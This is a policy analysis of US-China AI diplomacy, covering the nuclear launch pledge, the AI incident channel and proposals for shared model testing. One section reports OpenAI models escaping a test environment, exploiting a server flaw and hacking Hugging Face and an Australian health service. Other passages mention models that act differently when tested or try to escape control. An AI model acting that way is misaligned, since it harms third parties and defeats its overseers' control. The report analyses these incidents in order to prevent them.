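A leader's decision to launch is one step in a longer process. Satellites and radars pick up signs of an attack, and officers judge whether the signs are real. Staff prepare options, the leader chooses one, and crews receive the order and carry it out. The Lima sentence covers the leader's choice. The 2022 American policy requires a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" includes warning and advice. The Lima sentence mentions neither informing nor executing, so the United States agreed to something narrower with China than its own policy.

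A well-known near miss of the Cold War happened at the warning stage. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Petrov had no power to launch missiles. If software had done his job and passed on the alarm, Soviet leaders would still have had full control over whether to launch, but they might have decided based on false information.

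An example with invented numbers shows how easily a leader could misread such an alarm. Suppose an AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that on an ordinary day the chance of a real attack is one in a million. If the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

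In a grave crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in a thousand, the same alarm would be right about 91% of the time. How far to trust it therefore depends on how likely an attack already was, and sensors can't make that political judgement. A leader who has heard only that the system is "99% accurate", and has ten minutes to act, could easily misjudge how likely the alarm is to be right.

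Governments may still have reason to use AI in early warning, since better software might reduce false alarms or give leaders more time. But the Lima statement contains no rule on how far they may rely on it, or on whether a person must check its findings against other evidence.

Targeting advice raises a similar difficulty. If an AI system drafts three strike options and ranks them, the president still decides, but the software has chosen which options the president considers. It is also unclear whether a leader could satisfy the pledge by deciding in advance. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders. A government that gave an AI system standing instructions to retaliate could claim that a human had made the decision, perhaps years earlier.

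The statement also does not cover using AI to attack the other side's nuclear command systems, which Kahl's proposed addition would address. A leader who loses contact with the nuclear forces, or receives false data from them, loses some human control even if the leader's own government has delegated nothing to a machine.

### A policy restated or a precedent

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and context of their announcement. Each government had its own reasons for keeping AI out of the launch decision, and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. The record supports this for the United States, which had its 2022 policy and, according to GZERO Media, had issued an explicit prohibition in a national security memo the month before Lima. China had published no equivalent. Its leaders may well have held the same view privately, but after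 Lima other governments could cite a public statement of it.

That gives the statement some value even if it changed neither country's plans. By the test that scholars of norms use, a government that handed the launch decision to AI would now have to explain itself. MacCarthy and Schonander think the Lima statement might be a model for later understandings, though they advise the two governments against seeking shared norms in their current AI talks. Sullivan made only a slightly stronger claim, calling it an important first step in dealing with a long-term strategic risk, according to the American public radio station WUTC (2024).

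The pledge has no means of verification, and it is hard to see how it could have any. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer or a program is assessing the radar data inside a command post. Verification matters less for the launch decision itself, because few leaders want to give up the most important power they hold, so they have little to gain by cheating. They would be more tempted if they feared that a surprise attack could kill them before they responded, because automatic retaliation would then seem to ensure a response.

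Confidence in AI could also weaken the pledge. Schneider argued in the Brookings webinar that whether governments believe a system equals human intelligence matters more than whether it really does, because that belief will determine which strategic decisions they hand over. The presidents endorsed human control when delegating a nuclear launch seemed reckless to almost everyone, and the pledge will be harder to keep if advisers start to argue that AI has better judgement than people.

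Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, has so far not made the pledge. Vladimir Putin, Trump and Xi issued a joint text in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text does not mention AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that the leaders gave no date for the dialogue, and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two. If the dialogue takes place, the Lima sentence would be an easy item to start with, since two of the three governments have already accepted it.

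### What Bessent said about military decisions

On 20 November 2026, the day after the summit, Bessent described the agreement on military AI to the American channel CNBC. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using "SI" for AI. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the first version would cover even a single shot by a single drone, while the last covers only the start of large operations.

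The Chinese account differs again. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and reports no agreement on military decisions. It reports that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy. Xi had already urged human control at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

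Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on things that never reach the official summaries. But he listed the agreement among the main achievements of a trip that Renshaw and Hunnicutt judged to have produced few tangible victories, so he had a reason to present it favourably. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. The two published accounts of the Lima meeting, by contrast, contained the same sentence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, which would be an obvious occasion to put the agreement in writing.

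If they do, much will depend on the word "involved". Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against an enemy's air defences. A person could be involved in at least four ways:

- An officer looks at each target and approves or refuses each strike.
- An officer approves a list of targets beforehand, and the drones decide when and how to attack them.
- The drones choose their own targets while an officer watches and can call off an attack.
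- An officer orders the operation, and no one intervenes after that.

All four would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human launched the operation. Only the first clearly gives a person control over each use of force, but it can require many officers. If the swarm found 300 targets in ten minutes, one officer would have two seconds for each. Giving each target 30 seconds would take 15 officers working continuously. An officer who only watches faces the same problem, because the power to refuse a strike is of little use if it is over before anyone can judge it.

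The strict reading would also apply to weapons that both countries already rely on. Their warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a missile may be only seconds away. Neither navy is likely to give these up, so a workable rule would have to either exempt defence against missiles or count the officer who switches the gun to automatic as "involved".

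A pledge limited to "major" operations would exclude some dangerous incidents. A single drone shooting down a patrol aircraft would not be a major operation, but it could start a crisis. Kahl's proposed pledge on peacetime encounters would cover that case, but Bessent's narrower versions would not. Sun Chenghao's approach sets the human role task by task, so one word would not have to cover everything from a missile defence gun to an invasion.

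### Where each country stands on autonomous weapons

Read broadly, Bessent's claim would mean a real change in American policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for human judgment but does not require a person to approve each target. It relies on testing, training and review by senior officials before the military develops or fields certain systems. At the United Nations, the United States has opposed a new treaty on these weapons, arguing that existing law governs them and that their greater precision could spare civilians.

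China has been more willing than the United States to discuss a ban, but the ban it supports is narrow. In 2018 its diplomats said they supported prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. The five-trait definition in its 2022 working paper then excluded most real weapons from the prohibition. China can therefore favour a prohibition in principle and keep building most of what its armed forces might want. The United States gives its military similar freedom but opposes a treaty more openly.

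The two countries also differ in how open they are about national policy. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI and that the American team was still waiting for comparable public documents from the Chinese side. The published policies make it easier to hold Washington to its own standards. Without Chinese equivalents, it is harder to tell whether a joint statement requires anything new of Beijing.

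Neither the United States nor China has consistently been more supportive than the other of UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. In December 2023, the United States voted for a resolution on the dangers of these weapons, while China abstained. In November 2025, under Trump, the United States voted against a resolution on the same subject, and China abstained again.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

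The main American attempt to set a wider norm is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department presented in February 2023 and revised that November. It is not legally binding, but states that endorse it pledge to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, test systems, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

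The first version of the declaration also asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped this passage from the November text. A year later, a shorter form of the same idea was the only point on military AI that appeared in both Biden's and Xi's accounts of their meeting.

A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began at The Hague in February 2023, hosted by the Netherlands in partnership with South Korea. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed its general call for responsible use. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed *Blueprint for Action*, which again called for human control over actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The United States endorsed it and China did not. China may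 have had other objections to the document, but two months later in Lima it accepted a sentence on human control that did not include the words "inform" and "execute".

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed (sponsor) | Did not endorse |
| REAIM *Blueprint for Action*, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
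| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. At a Hong Kong forum covered in Chen and Chen's *Chinese and US experts agree*, Sun described active engagement by the major powers as the basis on which countries of the Global South would take part in governing AI. He thought rules for military AI could be common ground for Washington and Beijing, but that the tension between them made cooperation "logically difficult".

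## Official talks and the channel for warning of AI incidents

Colin Kahl's proposed procedure for explaining an AI accident depends on officials who are used to talking to each other. The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then held no more until September 2026, during trade negotiations in New York. Within a week they had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have not published any rules for it.

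### The Geneva meeting

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official AI talks in California in November 2023, but their governments described the plan differently. *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings before the talks began, noted that the White House wrote of addressing "the risks of advanced AI systems", while Xinhua simply listed the dialogue as one area for more cooperation. It warned that without common objectives the governments would create "another forum for ritual airing of grievances". It advised them to leave out US export controls on chips and China's use of AI for domestic surveillance.

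The delegations in Geneva were poorly matched. Tarun Chhabra, a technology specialist on the US National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. Yang brought officials with expertise from the science and industry ministries, but he was a diplomat who handled relations with the United States, and the Americans had come to discuss a technology. The Chinese complaint about American restrictions was one of the subjects Brookings had advised leaving out.

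No second round of talks followed. Biden and Xi still reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November, so the leaders could agree on a one-sentence commitment without a working dialogue on AI. A warning system is harder to arrange at a summit because officials have to agree on how to run it.

### How the talks restarted

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from the public because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In May, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks in Beijing.

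The timing suggests that Mythos probably prompted the agreement, but the evidence is circumstantial. When the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, its spokesman said that two leading AI powers needed to work together on development and governance, but he mentioned no particular model or danger, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Later American actions fit the explanation better than the spokesman's remarks do. The administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June, and by September it reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with the Chinese.

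Others have explained the American interest differently. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose little. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators suggested that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. The May agreement came before those partnerships, so they can't explain it.

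In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the newly announced channels would achieve. Preparations were slow. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that in late July officials were planning to meet before Xi's September visit to Washington but had not fixed a date. At the start of September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, complained that Beijing had still not publicly set out an agenda, leaving the Americans to shape much of it.

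### Bessent's proposal and the September texts

On 20 September Scott Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. Greer said that export controls on chips were not under discussion. Excluding them avoided the argument that had dominated Geneva, but it also removed the subject that Beijing most wanted to reopen.

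China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade teams meet often and have their presidents' attention, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But AI is now one item in a larger negotiation, and a collapse of the tariff talks could end the AI dialogue too. Trade negotiators are also unlikely to be the first to hear of an AI accident.

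Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then published separate texts. The Chinese wording below comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The American wording comes from the White House statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

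| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Chinese ministry did not use the term "super intelligence", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses the term broadly, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But elsewhere it usually means AI that far surpasses people, so an official who preferred that meaning could argue that an accident with an ordinary model does not need reporting.

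The Chinese ministry put AI seventh on its list of eight results. It added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, saw this attention to working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable.

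The memorandum would overlap with the AI channel, although it is not specifically about AI. If a drone swarm shot down an aircraft by mistake, the militaries would presumably handle it. If a company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into a power grid's computers, officials might use the AI channel, the military line or both. Two offices could then give the other government different accounts of the same accident, unless officials had decided beforehand which office would speak.

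### The exchange due in November

Bessent set out American expectations for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Beijing had publicly committed only to discussing risks and benefits. A week after the speech, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

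When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, Xinhua reported. Bessent later described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne, while Trump opposed global AI rules, according to Euronews. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente.

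No published account shows that the exchange due in November took place. Neither September text specifies who must take part, so the governments could count the presidents' conversation as that exchange, but there is no sign that they do. Brookings' online event on 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), treated the future of both the dialogue and the channel as an open question.

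Experts had modest hopes for the first meeting. At a Brookings discussion in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, considered both feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If the exchange has only been postponed, the presidents' meeting in Miami in December would be a natural time to set a new date.

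### What the governments have decided about the channel

The channel cannot work as a warning system until four questions are answered. Bessent's remarks partly answer the first two, but the other two remain almost entirely open.

| Question | What is public | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | Bessent has spoken of national security events and, later, of serious incidents involving a country's own models | How serious an incident must be, who judges it, and whether harm to a third country counts |
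| Who sends and receives it? | One government alerts the other directly | Which agencies staff the channel, at what hours, and how companies report to them |
| What must it contain? | It should come promptly | Which facts officials must give, and how sure they must be |
| What follows? | Nothing | Whether the receiver must reply, offer help or hold back from retaliation |

Bessent has described the trigger for a warning in two ways. One is a "national security event," which is defined by its consequences, whatever the cause. The other is a "serious incident" involving a country's own models, so someone has to know whose model was responsible before the duty to warn applies. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for an alert and a common understanding of how to respond to one. A technical failure could therefore still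 look like an attack, EconoTimes reported.

Seventeen days before Bessent met He, Xiao had proposed that the two countries start by having their relevant agencies name emergency contact points, which could develop into a fuller crisis mechanism as trust grew. Xiao recommends this modest step partly because of an "expertise-authority gap," in which companies and universities know most about frontier models but governments have the authority to manage a crisis. An official who took an emergency call could do little right away without access to engineers.

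Xiao's list of subjects for such communication is much wider than Bessent's. It covers:

- major AI safety incidents
- unexpected behaviour by frontier models
- significant cyber events that involve AI
- large-scale AI failures in critical infrastructure
- notices of vulnerabilities in AI systems

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both countries have joined, is a useful precedent. Governments negotiated it after the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. It requires a state to give notice if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety, and to name a contact point that is always available. AI has no equivalent of radiation that a neighbour's instruments can detect, so the two governments would depend more on each other's honesty.

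Chan's approach, which he calls "selective sharing", would postpone the hardest decisions, such as exactly what each side must disclose. The governments would first exchange limited information about incidents that worry them, beginning with cases that are already public, and expand the arrangement gradually. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was similarly doubtful about treating AI as an arms-control problem at this stage, because the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Selective sharing suits those conditions. Discussing only public cases would give officials practice at talking to each other, but it would provide very little early warning.

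### The Hugging Face incident, step by step

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for developers. One of the OpenAI models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was for internal research only. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests.

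The channel did not exist at the time. The table shows what it might have required under a narrow threshold, limited to national security events, and under a broad threshold that follows Xiao's list. The early dates come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Narrow threshold | Broad threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents gain indirect access to the internet during training | No alert | Alert, if OpenAI notices and tells the government |
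| 26 June to 4 July | Agents exploit an unknown flaw in a software server, which later fails; OpenAI cuts off their access and repairs the flaw | Probably no alert | Alert about the behaviour and the flaw |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Perhaps, but the cause is unknown | Alert, with the same difficulty |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | Perhaps | Alert, if officials have not already sent one |
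| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside firms publish technical reports | Follow-up to any alert | Follow-up |

**May to early July.** At first the agents affected only OpenAI's own systems. The US government would have had nothing to report unless the company told it, and the September passages on the channel do not mention companies. Even if OpenAI had promptly reported the flaw in the server, Washington would have faced a dilemma over whether to warn China. Other companies use the same software, so a warning could have helped Chinese users protect themselves. But a warning sent before everyone had installed the fix would also have pointed Chinese hackers to the flaw.

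OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Until then, no government could have truthfully named the cause, and American officials would not have known that they had anything to report under a rule about a country's "own models".

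The delay would have been far more dangerous if the victim had been a Chinese company. Its engineers would have seen a skilled intrusion and might have traced it to the United States, and Beijing could easily have suspected an American intelligence agency. China would then have needed to use the channel first, to ask whether Washington knew anything. Washington would have had to question its AI companies and reply by a fixed deadline, even if only to say that it did not know yet.

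Under Qi Haotian's template for such calls, the first message could have included the time of the intrusion, the affected sector, a note that confidence about the cause was low, and the fact that Hugging Face had cancelled the credentials.

After OpenAI had identified the agents as its own, the US government could have sent a much better message, giving the cause, the measures taken to contain the agents, and an assurance that no government had directed them. Once OpenAI had made its announcement, only the assurance would have been new, but it would still have been worth giving because a company cannot speak for its government.

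The day before, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A broad threshold would thus have produced two alerts in two days. In June another OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. This case comes closest of the three to a national security event because it involved a foreign government's system. But Australia's government most needed the warning, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have reached it.

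OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after accepting responsibility. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that the company had still not disclosed. A rule requiring a full explanation in the first alert would have delayed the alert until it was useless. A short first message with later updates would work better, as long as the receiving government accepts that the early details may be wrong.

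Xiao notes that Hugging Face reportedly contained the incident with help from an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The response to an alert could therefore include technical help as well as a promise not to retaliate, although US officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models.

### False alarms, secrecy and blame

Officials who decide whether to send an alert have to compare its cost with that of staying silent. Let *p* be the probability that the other government would otherwise mistake the incident for an attack, *L* the cost of the resulting crisis and *C* the cost of the alert. If an alert would prevent the mistake, it is worth sending when

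*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis would cause a loss of 500 units and an alert a loss of only 1, in staff time. Officials should then send an alert whenever *p* is above 0.2%. About 499 of every 500 alerts near that threshold would be unnecessary. Now suppose that admitting the accident would also embarrass the government and invite sanctions, raising *C* to 50. The threshold would rise to 10%, and officials would keep quiet about an incident with a 5% chance of starting a crisis.

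A channel that prevents crises would therefore carry many alerts about incidents that come to nothing. The officials who receive them can tolerate this if they expect it, but they will soon stop treating alerts as urgent if every one is marked urgent. The governments could separate routine notices, for example about software flaws, from emergency calls. This would suit Xiao's list better than a single threshold would, because only some of the subjects on it can wait for days.

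Companies and governments have different reasons to keep AI incidents secret. A company may fear revealing how its models work or how badly it guarded them. An intelligence agency that has detected a failure inside the other country will not want to show how it found out. Selective sharing protects both, but it is slower. In the Hugging Face case, officials who relied on public information would have waited until 21 July, eight weeks after the agents first reached the internet.

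Blame may be the most serious obstacle, because each government already uses the other's failures against it. Xiao says that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after American complaints that they had copied the abilities of US models. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. A government has good reason not to send an alert if it expects the alert to be used as evidence for a ban. Hugging Face's chief executive, by contrast, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, but the two companies had no rivalry between states to consider.

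Qi would only keep blame out of the call itself. The two governments could also promise not to cite an alert as grounds for new restrictions. This promise would be hard to enforce, since a government can always find another reason for a sanction, but breaking it openly would end useful alerts.

A government could also attack deliberately and then use the channel to blame a runaway model. An early warning is more believable than an explanation given after the victim complains, because an attacker who warns the target before the damage is done loses the advantage of surprise. The governments would also have less reason to doubt each other if they had agreed beforehand on what evidence should follow a warning, such as records of what the model did.

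A channel for warnings is useless if no one answers. In February 2023, just after American forces had shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. An article by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, calls in its title for "a habit of talking" before any such emergency. The operators of the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow had such a habit. They sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so that both capitals knew the line worked and someone was there to read the messages.

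## Proposals for shared testing and for preventing misuse

Besides an incident channel, which helps only after something has gone wrong, experts in both countries have proposed that the two governments compare how they test models before release and how they keep criminals and terrorists from gaining dangerous abilities. Under most of these proposals, the governments would exchange methods, and neither would have to slow its own work.

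### Xiao Qian's agenda

In the September 2026 article that proposed emergency contact points, Xiao also set out an agenda for the renewed official dialogue. It covers misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced AI systems, and systemic risks to society. Xiao took these three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review to which both countries have contributed.

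Xiao thinks preventing misuse offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two governments would identify categories of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and explore voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. They would also work together against terrorists, international criminal groups and AI-enabled fraud. Finally, they would make their systems for marking AI-generated media compatible, so that a label added in one country could be read in the other.

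The article gives no examples of what a negative list might contain, but one entry could be releasing an AI agent that spreads from computer to computer and that its makers cannot recall. Criminals would not obey such a list, but it could restrain the governments themselves or commit each of them to prosecute offenders on its own territory, so this part of the agenda goes somewhat beyond exchanging methods. The two governments' 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage is a discouraging precedent. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, calls it short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A list that described actions and targets, such as any attack on a hospital's computers, would avoid arguments about motive, though investigators would still have to establish who was responsible.

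Xiao proposes a joint technical working group on malfunctions, which would meet regularly to compare methods of evaluating models, expectations for testing before release, and ways of classifying risks and reporting incidents. The scientists would need safe places to meet, online or in third countries. Xiao says researchers should be able to take part without worrying that doing so will make future travel or academic exchanges harder.

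The systemic risks include harm to children and the effects of AI on jobs and education. Xiao expects these to be the least sensitive subjects and the easiest way for the governments to show goodwill. They are also the furthest from the dangers that prompted the dialogue, so talks on child safety could go well without reducing the risk of a biological attack.

Tsinghua researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng had recommended some of this in January 2024. They argued that the two countries had more room for agreement on crime, terrorism and AI-generated media than on military matters, according to the translation in CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They thought that talk of superintelligent AI wiping out humanity had a touch of science fiction. Xiao's agenda does not discuss extinction, but it has a separate section on malfunctioning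 frontier models.

### A narrower exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a shorter list of risks: models that help with cyberattacks, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to create or use, and unreliable models whose mistakes could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. They chose risks that specialists can treat as technical problems. For each one, officials would exchange methods for testing a model before release, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They would also compare ways of reducing the risk, such as keeping a model inside a secure environment.

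In the exchange, each side would choose what to share, give regular updates and contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened. The two sides would not negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. They mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, and advise Washington to send someone of comparable political standing along with its specialists.

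They would keep three subjects out of the talks: export controls, Chinese access to the most capable American models, and any pressure on China to give up open-source models, which users can download and modify. Washington would not discuss such access. Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request for Claude Mythos, and in June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreign access even to the safer version, Claude Fable 5. Almost all of China's models are open source, and Beijing would see pressure to give them up as an attempt to hold back its industry. The experts could still discuss how to make open models safer. Users can remove a developer's safeguards after downloading a model, and no one in either country has solved that problem.

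### Parallel action

The idea behind this kind of exchange, "AI safety in parallel", comes from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Each country reduces the risks of its own AI because it believes this serves its national security, whatever the other does. Talks help both do this better and let each see roughly what the other is doing.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that testing a model for dangerous abilities would prevent 5 units of harm to a country from accidents but cause 6 units of harm through delay. The country would have no reason to test. If its experts learned a quicker method from the other side that reduced the harm from delay to 2 units, the country would gain 3 units by testing, even if its rival tested nothing and no promises were made.

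Suppose that holding a model back for six months would prevent 12 units of losses from accidents. The country would lose 20 units from the delay if its rival pressed ahead, but only 4 if the rival also waited. Overall, it would lose 8 by waiting alone, but each country would gain 8 if both waited. Parallel action cannot get both to wait, because each country's choice depends on the other's. That would require mutual limits, and Sheehan doubts that binding agreements "with real teeth" are possible now. He treats them as a bonus and concedes that his approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

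Sheehan most wants the two sides to share tests of whether models can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. According to China Daily, he also raised the problem of models that behave differently when they detect a test, at the Brookings discussion in October 2026. He thinks Americans could learn from China's system of registering and testing models, although he does not want the United States to copy Chinese regulation, much of which conflicts with American ideas of free speech.

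The talks would not require trust, because in a detailed conversation the Americans can usually tell whether Chinese officials have thought hard about a risk. They would not have to rely on an official's assurance that Beijing takes it "very seriously". Sheehan acknowledges that a government may understand a risk and still not act on it.

| | Xiao | MacCarthy and Schonander | Sheehan |
|---|---|---|---|
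| Subjects | Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks | Cyberattacks, weapons and dangerously unreliable models | Tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards and experience of regulation |
| Form | Official dialogue with a joint technical working group | Regular exchange between technical officials | Official dialogue, with Track II for less sensitive subjects |
| Sanctions and export controls | No new restrictions immediately before a dialogue | Dealt with separately | No bargaining over chips |

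The last row contains the main disagreement. Xiao believes that the obstacles are more political than technical, and that new sanctions just before a meeting could ruin it. Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not make AI safe. These positions are compatible in principle, since Xiao asks only that sanctions not come just before a meeting. In practice, US agencies impose restrictions for many reasons, and officials who want tighter controls would be unwilling to schedule them around a dialogue.

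### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* offers a more systematic way to choose subjects. In April 2024, Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and six colleagues collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. The documents included laws, regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

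Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line in the original. They marked 430 relevant passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, and sorted them by type of risk and method of governance, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries' views on each subject overlapped, and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

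| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together for consultation |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that no one can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
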